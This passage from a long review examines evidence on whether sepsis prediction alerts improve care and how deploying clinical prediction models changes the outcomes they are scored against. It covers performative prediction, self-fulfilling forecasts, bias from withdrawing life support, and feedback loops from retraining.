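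The university then started using COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it sent alerts to nurses. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They used the earlier data to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER, allowing for the season, longer-term trends and the mix of patients.

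| | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all recommended sepsis care on time | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

Boussina and colleagues report that the actual death rate was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths. The recorded death rate fell by only 0.8 points, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would have risen. A winter rise is plausible, since the later period ran from December to April, but the study had no group of patients without COMPOSER over the same months to confirm it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

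The improvement in care also looks too small to explain such a large drop in mortality. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, as the New York study estimated, the average patient would have to get antibiotics about five hours sooner to cut mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. Better use of fluids may have contributed, and the New York estimate could be too low, but the gap between five hours and the actual improvement is large.

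Another possible explanation is that the group of patients counted as having sepsis changed. As in the test of Epic's version 2, live alerts could create new Sepsis-3 cases by prompting orders, and the mildly ill patients this added would probably survive. The two departments recorded 7.2 cases a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, while deaths among those patients stayed at about 0.75 a day, so the death rate fell because there were more cases. A busier winter could also explain the increase, and typical severity at onset was the same in both periods, which counts against a large influx of mild cases.

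Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alerts saved lives by prompting nurses to call a doctor. Nurses said they would call one immediately for about 55% of alerts. For a typical 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours when the nurse said they would call and 14.5 hours when the nurse answered that no infection was suspected. But patients tend to get antibiotics later when nobody suspects an infection, with or without an alert. When the nurse answered that treatment or tests were already under way, antibiotics came less than an hour later than when the nurse said they would call a doctor. The nurses' answers probably reflected how obvious the infection was.

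### Epic's alert and the time to antibiotics

MetroHealth followed its silent run of Epic's model with a randomised study. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the study, which assigned 598 emergency department patients to usual sepsis care or usual care plus the alert. The alert appeared as a flag in the record and notified the department's pharmacist.

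Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the following 28 days they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The alert did not increase the overall use of antibiotics or fluids. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports no significant difference between the groups in deaths in hospital or length of stay.

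In Michigan, this same version had done no better than chance before treatment began. It may have been more accurate in Cleveland, but an alert can save 42 minutes without detecting sepsis before the doctor does. A pharmacist who learns that a patient probably needs antibiotics can prepare them or ask the doctor about the delay. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the pharmacist and how much from the flag. It was also small, and a gain of 1.6 days seems large for antibiotics given 42 minutes sooner, so that gain needs to be repeated elsewhere.

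Daniel Burgin and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about the same product, according to a conference report in The Hospitalist (2022). They reviewed 226 patients at one emergency department in 2019. Doctors ordered antibiotics after a median of 90.5 minutes for patients who scored six or more and 131.5 minutes for those who scored lower. Patients with high scores are usually sicker and would have been treated sooner anyway, so this difference doesn't show that the alert helped.

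Burgin pointed out that many alerts came after the order. In a subset of only 21 patients, those who scored high and met Sepsis-3, the median order came five minutes before the alert. A company that makes sepsis tests partly funded the work. The study is good evidence that the alerts often came late, but it had no patients for whom the alert was switched off, so it is weak evidence about whether the alerts changed care.

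A later comparison within one health system shows that before-and-after studies can mislead. One site introduced Epic's version 1 alert while the others used an alert based on the older SIRS criteria, a short list of signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heart rate. At the site with Epic's alert, the median time from arrival to the first antibiotic fell from 6.20 hours in an earlier period to 3.33 hours, an improvement of 2.87 hours after adjustment. But the median at the sites with the simpler alert was 3.22 hours, and after adjustment for differences between the patients, the comparison found no advantage for either system.

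In this comparison, a complex model gave no measurable advantage in speed over a simple rule. The sites were not randomised, and both groups had some kind of alert, so the result doesn't show that alerts are useless. Something other than the choice of model, such as staff training or more attention to sepsis, may have produced most of the improvement over time.

### What randomised trials have found

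The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025), also tested a simple rule, on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The rule was qSOFA, a score based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. At first the alert ran on every ward without staff seeing it. Every two months, the researchers made it visible to staff on five more wards, chosen at random. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower, in relative terms, when staff could see the alerts.

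This design compares the same alert when visible and when hidden, so it comes much closer than the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER to measuring the effect of the warning. Its main weakness is that the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and more wards had visible alerts as the pandemic went on. The analysis therefore has to separate the effect of the alerts from changes in patients and treatment over the same months.

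The qSOFA rule does not use clinicians' orders or learned weights, so its success can't come from copying doctors' suspicions. It may have prompted staff to reassess patients whose abnormal signs were already on the chart. It was compared with no screening, which may explain why a basic alert helped here while Epic's model did not outperform a simple alert elsewhere.

There is less randomised evidence for learned models. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies and found only three that reported effects on care or patients rather than accuracy alone. One was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Boussina and colleagues also cite an American trial of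 142 patients that reported fewer deaths and shorter stays. The control group had an existing sepsis detector, but staff knew which group each patient was in, and the trial was far too small to estimate mortality reliably.

Another trial tested a bedside display of each patient's changing risk, based partly on continuous heart and breathing signals. These signals depend much less on what doctors order, so they should be well suited to warning of problems nobody suspects. The display did not improve outcomes. However, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, tending to put sicker patients in them, and the researchers had to exclude everyone who was moved. This weakened the randomisation, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

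### How early accuracy translates into benefit

An alert can prevent a death from sepsis only if it comes before the necessary treatment, staff act on it, and treating the patient earlier changes the outcome. A model's accuracy before clinicians recognise sepsis bears mainly on the first condition.

Suppose an alert comes before antibiotics for 54 of 100 patients with sepsis, about the same share as in Cleveland's silent run. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* mentions a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. At that rate, staff would respond to alerts for seven of the 54 patients. At the 89% recorded for TREWS, they would respond for 48. If each of these 48 got antibiotics an hour sooner, and each hour reduced the risk of death by 0.7 percentage points, as the New York data suggest, the alert would save about one life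 for every 300 patients with sepsis.

Suppose nobody suspects the condition in ten of the 100 patients, and an alert gets them treated ten hours sooner. If the same rate held over ten hours, this would save 0.7 lives per 100 patients, twice as many as treating the other 48 an hour sooner. The German data, which showed clear harm only after six hours, suggest that finding the missed patients could help even more. But a model that is no better than chance before clinicians recognise the condition would find few of them.

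A model that is accurate before clinicians recognise the condition may still fail to help if its alerts are too frequent or vague for staff to trust. Clinicians at one hospital using TREWS preferred a later warning, so the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ failure before alerting. Singla and colleagues likewise argue that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 that reliably warns four hours earlier may be more useful than one with an AUROC of 0.93 whose alerts come late.

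An alert can also harm patients who don't have sepsis, which studies limited to patients with sepsis will miss. Boussina and colleagues did not examine whether COMPOSER led to unnecessary antibiotics for patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Tarabichi and colleagues found no increase in antibiotic use, but they studied only one department for five months.

The evidence a hospital should require therefore depends on how it plans to use the model. A developer who claims that a model finds patients whom doctors have overlooked needs to show that it is accurate before clinicians recognise the condition. Improved average treatment times cannot replace that evidence. A model meant to pass on a nurse's concern or speed up treatment that a doctor already intends to give can rely on clinicians' suspicions, but it should outperform a simple rule or a timer that starts with the first order.

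## How does using a model change the outcomes it is scored against?

If a model's warning leads to effective treatment, the patient may never have the predicted event, and an evaluator who later checks the record will count the warning as a false alarm. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, predicting rain has no effect on whether it falls. Researchers use the term performative prediction when deploying a model changes the data later used to judge it. In medicine, this can make a helpful model look inaccurate or a harmful one look accurate.

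### Risk with and without treatment

A patient's risk depends on what doctors do. For patients with characteristics *x*, let *r*₁(*x*) be the probability of the outcome if doctors treat them and *r*₀(*x*) the probability if they don't. The difference between the two is the effect of treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls these probabilities the potential risks and says that a patient and doctor would ideally know both. But the record shows each patient's outcome only under the care they received. If a woman received antibiotics, it doesn't show what would have happened to her without them.

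Let π(*x*), the treatment policy, be the share of these patients whom doctors treat. As in the pneumonia example, the recorded risk is an average over the care that patients receive:

R(*x*) = π(*x*) *r*₁(*x*) + [1 − π(*x*)] *r*₀(*x*)

In that example, the recorded risk for patients with asthma was 6% because doctors sent 90% of them to intensive care. If doctors had sent only half of these patients, the recorded risk would have been 10%. A model trained on these records estimates R(*x*) under the policy doctors followed at the time, which van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care".

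The paper's current example is QRISK3, which British family doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored the statins that people started taking during those ten years. A low score may therefore mean that someone is at low risk even without statins, or that similar people stayed well because they later took them. The concern is old, and the paper cites a 1987 article which stated that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action".

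Deploying a model changes the treatment policy, because doctors now treat patients partly according to their scores. If π₀ is the old policy and π₁ the new one, the recorded risk changes by

[π₁(*x*) − π₀(*x*)] × [*r*₁(*x*) − *r*₀(*x*)]

The change in recorded risk from using a model equals the change in the share of patients treated multiplied by the effect of the treatment. If either is zero, the recorded risk stays the same.

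### A useful warning that looks wrong

A prediction is self-defeating when it prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 2% of the other 900 would deteriorate. Once the hospital starts using the model, staff give all the flagged patients extra treatment, which halves their risk.

| | Before use | In use |
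|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| Specificity | 94% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Using the model has prevented 20 events, but every measure of its accuracy has fallen, even though it flags the same patients for the same reasons as before. Sensitivity drops because the prevented events are absent from the record, while the 18 that the model missed remain. Calibration worsens because the model predicts 58 events and only 38 occur.

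A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. If treatment lowered the flagged patients' risk to 2%, the same as everyone else's, it would prevent 38 events and the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. If it prevented all 40, the AUROC would be 0.45.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, that the more a model and the treatment that follows it improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that refitting the model to new data is not always the right response, and proposed modelling the treatment and the outcome together.

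In a published reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agreed about the problem but thought the proposed solution insufficient. A doctor who sees an alert needs to know *r*₀, the patient's risk if nobody intervenes. A model trained on ordinary records estimates R instead, and so gives a low score to high-risk patients whom doctors have usually treated well. Adding treatment to the model as an input does not recover *r*₀, because doctors had reasons for choosing which patients to treat. Estimating *r*₀ properly requires methods for prediction under intervention, which estimate what would happen under a stated treatment.

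A hospital may give up a model that works. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the fall often doesn't happen, and they come to think the model overestimates the risk. In the example above, switching the model off would bring back the twenty events. If the hospital kept it running without showing staff its predictions, its AUROC would return to 0.81, which could look like proof that the model had recovered.

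Most of the evidence for this effect comes from reasoning and simulation. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), for instance, reports a simulation using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which using a model could worsen its own performance and that of other models.

### A harmful forecast that looks right

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely by changing treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to give it only to those expected to live longest. It trains a model on its own records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour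 is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow ones, so withholding it makes the early deaths the model predicted more likely.

Suppose 500 patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 500 have fast tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it.

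| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths | 500 | 600 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

After the change, 100 more people die, and the model's AUROC rises. Before it, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow tumours and 300 of the 500 people who died had fast ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards, 300 of the 400 survivors had slow tumours and 400 of the 600 people who died had fast ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.71. Survival now differs more between patients with slow and fast tumours, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better. The radiotherapy that the centre still provides does not improve survival for the patients who get it.

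The original forecast was correct, but the centre wrongly took a poor prognosis as a sign that treatment would do little good, although the model had not estimated the effect of treatment.

Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. For a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted, although ECMO might have saved them.

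Calibration does change in the tumour example, where the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive but only 20% do. In the earlier example, the model also predicted 40% for the flagged patients, and 20% had the event. The errors are the same size, but in the earlier example fewer patients deteriorated than predicted, while in the tumour example fewer survived. A hospital that checked whether patients did better or worse than predicted would at least have a reason to investigate. A hospital that only corrected the forecast to 20% would make the model accurate again but leave the harmful rule in place, and this problem grows when developers retrain a model repeatedly.

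The average error gives no warning at all. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review the theory of performative prediction, which replaces ordinary error with performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over records *z* drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the error on one record, and D(θ) is the data that arises once the model is in use. With the logarithmic error described earlier, the average error falls from 0.156 to 0.147 in the example where the model prevents twenty events, and from 0.67 to 0.63 in the example where it causes a hundred deaths. In both examples, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of 40% became rarer, and rarer outcomes produce fewer large errors. Minimising performative risk would therefore favour both models, because it doesn't measure whether patients do well.

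### When a rise in AUROC means harm

van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out in general when a model will harm patients and still appear to perform well. They study the simplest possible case. Each patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, and either has the outcome or doesn't. The model reads a single yes/no input, such as whether the tumour is growing fast, and doctors treat every patient whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The outcome can be desirable, such as survival, in which case doctors treat patients with a good forecast. It can also be undesirable, such as a heart attack, in which case they treat those at high risk.

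The paper defines two properties:

- A model with its threshold is *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it.
- A model is *harmful* to a group of patients if that group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one.

This definition of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the everyday meaning and concerns only the AUROC. A model that is self-fulfilling in this sense can be good for patients.

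The main theorem assumes that doctors treated either all of these patients or none of them under the old policy, that they treat one group and not the other under the new policy, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It shows that, under these conditions, more than a few isolated models are both self-fulfilling and harmful.

To see why, let *q* be the share of patients in the group with the higher forecast, *a* the rate of the outcome in that group and *b* the rate in the other group. Then

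sensitivity = *qa* / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*]

specificity = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) + *q*(1 − *a*)]

The model gives only two scores, so its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both rise if *a* rises or *b* falls, and both fall if the opposite happens. AUROC therefore rises whenever the two groups' outcomes move further apart in the direction the model predicted.

Only one group's treatment changes. If doctors used to treat nobody, they start treating the group with the higher forecast. If they used to treat everybody, they stop treating the group with the lower forecast. When the treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups, as an effective cancer treatment does for survival, AUROC rises either way, because starting treatment raises *a* and stopping it lowers *b*. But more cancer patients survive if doctors used to treat nobody, and fewer survive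 if they used to treat everybody. When the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, as a statin does for heart attacks, AUROC falls either way.

Therefore, if we know the old policy, the kind of outcome and whether AUROC rose or fell, we can tell whether patients gained or lost. The eight possible combinations are below.

| Outcome, and who gets treatment | Old policy | AUROC | What happened | Effect |
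|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, good forecast | Treat everyone | Rises | Patients with a poor forecast lost treatment and did worse | Harmful |
| Desirable, good forecast | Treat everyone | Falls | Patients with a poor forecast lost treatment and did better | Beneficial |
| Desirable, good forecast | Treat no one | Rises | Patients with a good forecast gained treatment and did better | Beneficial |
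| Desirable, good forecast | Treat no one | Falls | Patients with a good forecast gained treatment and did worse | Harmful |
| Undesirable, high risk | Treat everyone | Rises | Low-risk patients lost treatment and did better | Beneficial |
| Undesirable, high risk | Treat everyone | Falls | Low-risk patients lost treatment and did worse | Harmful |
| Undesirable, high risk | Treat no one | Rises | High-risk patients gained treatment and did worse | Harmful |
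| Undesirable, high risk | Treat no one | Falls | High-risk patients gained treatment and did better | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is the first row, and the warning that prevented twenty events is the last. AUROC rises in four rows and falls in four, and each group has two harmful cases and two beneficial ones. Whether AUROC rises or falls therefore doesn't, on its own, indicate harm.

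The pneumonia example shows that AUROC can fall when using a model harms patients. Suppose there are 500 patients with asthma, of whom 6% die under current care, and 500 without, of whom 10% die. A hospital trusts the model's low forecast for the patients with asthma and stops sending them to intensive care, so 15% of them die. Deaths rise from 80 to 125, and the AUROC drops from 0.57 to 0.44. A manager who had read only about AUROC falling because a model helped prevent deaths might mistake this drop for a sign of success.

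The proof doesn't use the model's accuracy before deployment. A model with an excellent AUROC on past records can be as harmful as a poor one, because the harm depends on the effect of treatment in the group whose treatment changes.

Sepsis alerts direct treatment towards high-risk patients. In theory, if the treatment helps every group, it can't cause a rise in AUROC, which makes a harmful self-fulfilling prediction less of a concern. That risk is greatest where doctors reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention ventilators during a pandemic and the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile.

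### The numerical experiment

To find out whether such cases need extreme conditions, they calculated the results for a large grid of invented populations. The probability of the outcome followed a logistic model:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*t* + β₃*xt*

Here *x* is the yes/no input, *t* is 1 for treatment and 0 for none, and the interaction term β₃ allows the treatment to work better in one group than in the other. The preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) lists the values. The group with *x* = 1 made up 20% or 50% of patients, and its odds of the outcome were between 1.1 and 2.5 times those of the other group. The treatment and the interaction each multiplied the odds by between 0.4 and 2.5. With both old policies and both kinds of outcome, there were 4,840 combinations. The researchers dropped those where the input was unrelated to the outcome.

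Harmful models whose AUROC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, appeared across the grid, including where the treatment worked equally well in both groups. Excluding treatments that do harm on average, which regulators would be unlikely to approve, did not eliminate these models.

In one setting from the grid, half the patients have *x* = 1, which multiplies the odds of survival by 1.8, and treatment multiplies the odds by 1.8 in both groups. Doctors treat everyone at first, then only the group with the better forecast. Survival in the other group falls from 52% to 38%, and the AUROC rises from 0.57 to 0.64.

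The experiment shows that ordinary-sized effects are enough. It can't show how often hospitals deploy such models, because the researchers chose the grid and used no patient data.

### Where the simple case stops applying

Doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. Their decisions usually already depend on the patient, in which case a new model changes treatment in both groups at once and the eight-row table no longer applies.

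Suppose two hospitals each have 2,000 patients and have been treating half of them, chosen without regard to risk. The treatment halves the risk of a bad outcome, from 40% to 20% in high-risk patients and from 10% to 5% in the rest. Both hospitals then start using a model and treat all the high-risk patients and none of the others.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 1,000 | 200 |
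| Other patients | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Bad outcomes before | 375 | 195 |
| Bad outcomes after | 300 | 220 |
| AUROC before | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| AUROC after | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The AUROC falls by a similar amount at both hospitals, but Hospital 1 has 75 fewer bad outcomes and Hospital 2 has 25 more. Hospital 2 took the treatment away from so many lower-risk patients that the harm to them outweighed the benefit to the few high-risk patients.

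A model with many inputs is harder to analyze because it gives a range of scores instead of two, and a change in treatment near the threshold can affect the ranking in ways the simple formula doesn't capture. Patients with the same score may also respond differently to treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to future work. They advise against using the table as a routine check on new models and suggest it for retrospectively reviewing a model that a hospital adopted without proper evaluation.

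The theory also assumes that the label measures how patients fare, which isn't true of labels such as Sepsis-3 that depend on staff ordering cultures and antibiotics. Suppose the model that flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would be cases, also prompts cultures and antibiotics for ten more flagged patients who already had failing organs, and the treatment neither helps nor harms them. The record now shows 50 cases among the flagged patients, and the AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.84. Someone reading the table might conclude that the model had harmed high-risk patients, although they fared no differently. A live sepsis alert can therefore raise its measured accuracy by creating recorded cases and lower it by preventing cases, and the overall result doesn't separate the two effects.

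van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a beneficial effect on patients might put low scores such as those in the 2021 Michigan test of Epic's model in a new light. The numbers make this an unlikely explanation for most of the shortfall. Treated as a yes/no alert, the model had an AUROC of about 0.58 in that test. For successful treatment to have hidden a true value of 0.70, the alerts would have had to prevent about 1,200 further cases, or nearly three-fifths of all the sepsis that would have occurred among flagged patients. None of the alert studies described earlier suggests an effect of that size on the number of cases. The later finding that the model's scores tended to rise only after doctors had placed orders explains the poor result much better.

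### Calibration that survives deployment

The paper's other main result applies to a model that is perfectly calibrated on past records and remains so once doctors use it to decide whom to treat. In that case, for each group of patients, either the treatment policy didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

The proof follows from the formula for the change in recorded risk. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its prediction for each group equals both the old recorded risk and the new one, so the two risks are the same. The change in treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect must then be zero, which means that in each group either treatment did not change or it had no effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

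This result is striking because hospitals usually find stable calibration reassuring. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is too strong in at least one respect, since the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts and patients also care about other things. If the cancer centre had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not prolong their lives.

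Calibration is also never exact in practice. Earlier arithmetic suggested that a sepsis alert might save one life for every 300 patients with sepsis, which would lower their death rate by about 0.3 percentage points. In a group of 5,000 patients with a death rate of 10%, chance alone typically moves the rate by 0.4 points. A model could therefore save one life per 300 patients and still look as well calibrated as before.

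The proof also depends on the model having a single yes/no input, because each score then belongs to one kind of patient. With more inputs, different kinds of patients can share a score, and gains for some can offset losses for others. For example, 200 patients might all have a predicted risk of 30%, and a change in treatment might lower the risk to 20% for half of them and raise it to 40% for the rest. Sixty of them will still have the outcome, so the model stays calibrated even though the change helped half the patients and harmed the other half.

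If doctors act on a model's scores and their treatment strongly affects the predicted outcome, hospitals should expect the model's calibration to get worse. If a hospital sees no change, its staff may not be using the model.

### Withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis

Self-fulfilling predictions have been a concern in intensive care since long before hospitals had models trained on data. After a cardiac arrest, many patients whose hearts restart remain in a coma, and doctors use examinations, brain scans, blood tests and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to judge whether they will recover. If the prognosis is poor, doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) describes a hypothetical 62-year-old, Hans, for whom withdrawing life support may well have been reasonable, but whose death makes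 it impossible to find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

Many deaths after serious brain injury follow a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* (2024) studied people with serious head injuries at two Dutch trauma centres, where 123 of the 170 who died in hospital did so after staff withdrew this treatment. *Burying our mistakes* (2020) puts the share as high as 70% for acute brain injury in general, and cites several studies in which doctors' decisions to limit treatment correlated strongly with their own predictions that the patient was unlikely to survive.

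Once doctors withdraw life support, the patient is almost certain to die. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026), doctors withdrew life support from 69 patients because of a poor neurological prognosis after cardiac arrest. Of these, 68 died in the same hospital, and the other moved elsewhere.

Withdrawing life support can inflate the measured accuracy of a prognostic test. Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 comatose patients, ten of whom would recover with continued support. If all of them stayed on support, the test would be right for 90%. Now suppose that doctors withdraw support from 80 of the 100, regardless of which ones would have recovered. All 80 die, including eight of the ten. Two of the remaining 20 recover, so the test is recorded as right for 98%, because the eight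 preventable deaths count as correct predictions. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (2024) acknowledges that this bias typically makes tests look better than they are, and that its own attempt to allow for withdrawal could not remove the problem completely.

How many patients would have recovered is much harder to establish. The largest attempt is *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (2025), which covered 2,391 people comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 international experts reviewed their cases and judged that 913 (64%) had some chance of recovery.

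Some chance of recovery could still be a small chance. If the average chance among the 913 was 5%, about 46 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, compared with about 183 if it was 20%. The experts may also have been too pessimistic, because their judgements are themselves predictions, formed through years of practice in which patients with a poor prognosis often had support withdrawn. The study is therefore stronger evidence that doctors were uncertain about many of these patients than of how many died unnecessarily.

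Patients who stay on life support despite a poor prognosis provide a more direct test. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021) followed some who had left hospital in a coma or awake but unresponsive. None made an unexpected late recovery, which suggests that the hospital's predictions were mostly right. The hospital combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days before deciding, so the result is less informative about hospitals that decide sooner or on weaker evidence. Families who choose to continue treatment may also differ from those who don't.

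The mechanism is well established, because doctors withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis and patients die after the withdrawal. The number of deaths that result from mistaken forecasts remains very uncertain. The evidence also comes from doctors' judgement, so applying it to learned models is a further step. That step is plausible, since hospitals could use a model's forecast in the same decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) argues that the influence on outcomes would become more pervasive as more hospitals relied on such predictions.

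Researchers who run trials in these patients already take precautions. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025) describes the protocol for TEMP-CARE, a randomised trial of fever management after cardiac arrest. Staff may not withdraw life support because of a presumed poor outcome until after a formal assessment, 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. A doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received does the assessment and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. The wait prevents early pessimism from determining the result, and the blinding keeps knowledge of the treatment from influencing the prognosis. These precautions can't show what would have happened to patients whose life support doctors withdraw after the assessment if doctors had continued it.

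## What happens when a model is retrained on records it has influenced?

Hospitals retrain their models because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. During the first wave of COVID-19, such changes altered the pattern of sepsis alerts at several hospitals, and one temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist. Hospitals usually retrain a model on recent records, but if staff have been acting on its scores, those records include outcomes that the old version changed, and the new version is trained on them.

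### Predictions that swing back and forth

Suppose that 40% of a group of patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and that the treatment halves the risk to 20%. A hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more. It first trains its model on records from before the model existed, then retrains it every year on the latest year's records.

| Year | Predicted risk | Does the hospital treat the group? | Observed risk |
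|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | no | 40% |

Each version of the model matches the previous year's outcomes but is off by twenty percentage points in the year the hospital uses it. If the group has 1,000 patients a year, 200 more deteriorate in each year the group goes untreated than in a year when it is treated.

The swing happens only if the threshold lies between the two risks. At a threshold of 15%, the group would stay flagged at 20% and keep its treatment. Training on all past years instead of the latest one doesn't solve the problem. The prediction settles close to 30%, because treated years lower the average and untreated years raise it, and the hospital still treats the group only about every other year. That prediction is wrong for patients with and without treatment, though its steadiness might look reassuring.

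Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse the general case. They write each new prediction as a function of the last one:

new prediction = *h*(old prediction)

Here *h* gives the risk that the hospital observes when doctors act on the old prediction. A higher prediction leads to more treatment and so to a lower observed risk, so *h* slopes downwards and exactly one prediction equals the risk observed when doctors act on it. Repeated retraining settles on that prediction if the observed risk falls gently enough as the predicted risk rises. If, around that point, one extra percentage point of predicted risk lowers the observed risk by a point or more, the predictions end up alternating between two values.

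In the example, treatment cuts the risk by 20 points, so the predictions keep swinging if each extra point of predicted risk leads doctors to treat at least another 5% of the group. A fixed threshold is the extreme case, because treatment jumps from nobody to everybody when the score crosses it. Suppose instead that doctors treat patients in proportion to the score, all of them at 40% and half of them at 20%. Successive versions of the model then predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and settle at 26.7%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, because it predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on its prediction. But a third of the patients go untreated, so 67 more patients in every 1,000 deteriorate than if doctors treated them all.

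Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. Once most people are vaccinated, the measured risk of flu is low, and someone looking only at recent data might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine. The same thing can happen with a single input to a model. If doctors learn from a score that a certain drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, they take patients off it. A new version fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce a version with worse observed accuracy, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

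The analysis of repeated retraining assumes that each version fits its data perfectly and ignores data from earlier years, and that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. In practice, doctors would probably notice if a familiar kind of patient stopped triggering alerts. Some would keep treating those patients anyway, so the scores would swing less from one version to the next.

### Predictions that lock in

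Balcarcel and colleagues use a hypothetical update to show how retraining could worsen the ECMO example, in which a predicted survival of 9% kept transplant patients with severe lung failure off the machine. Over the next five years, these patients don't get ECMO and more of them die. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival, and the exclusion continues.

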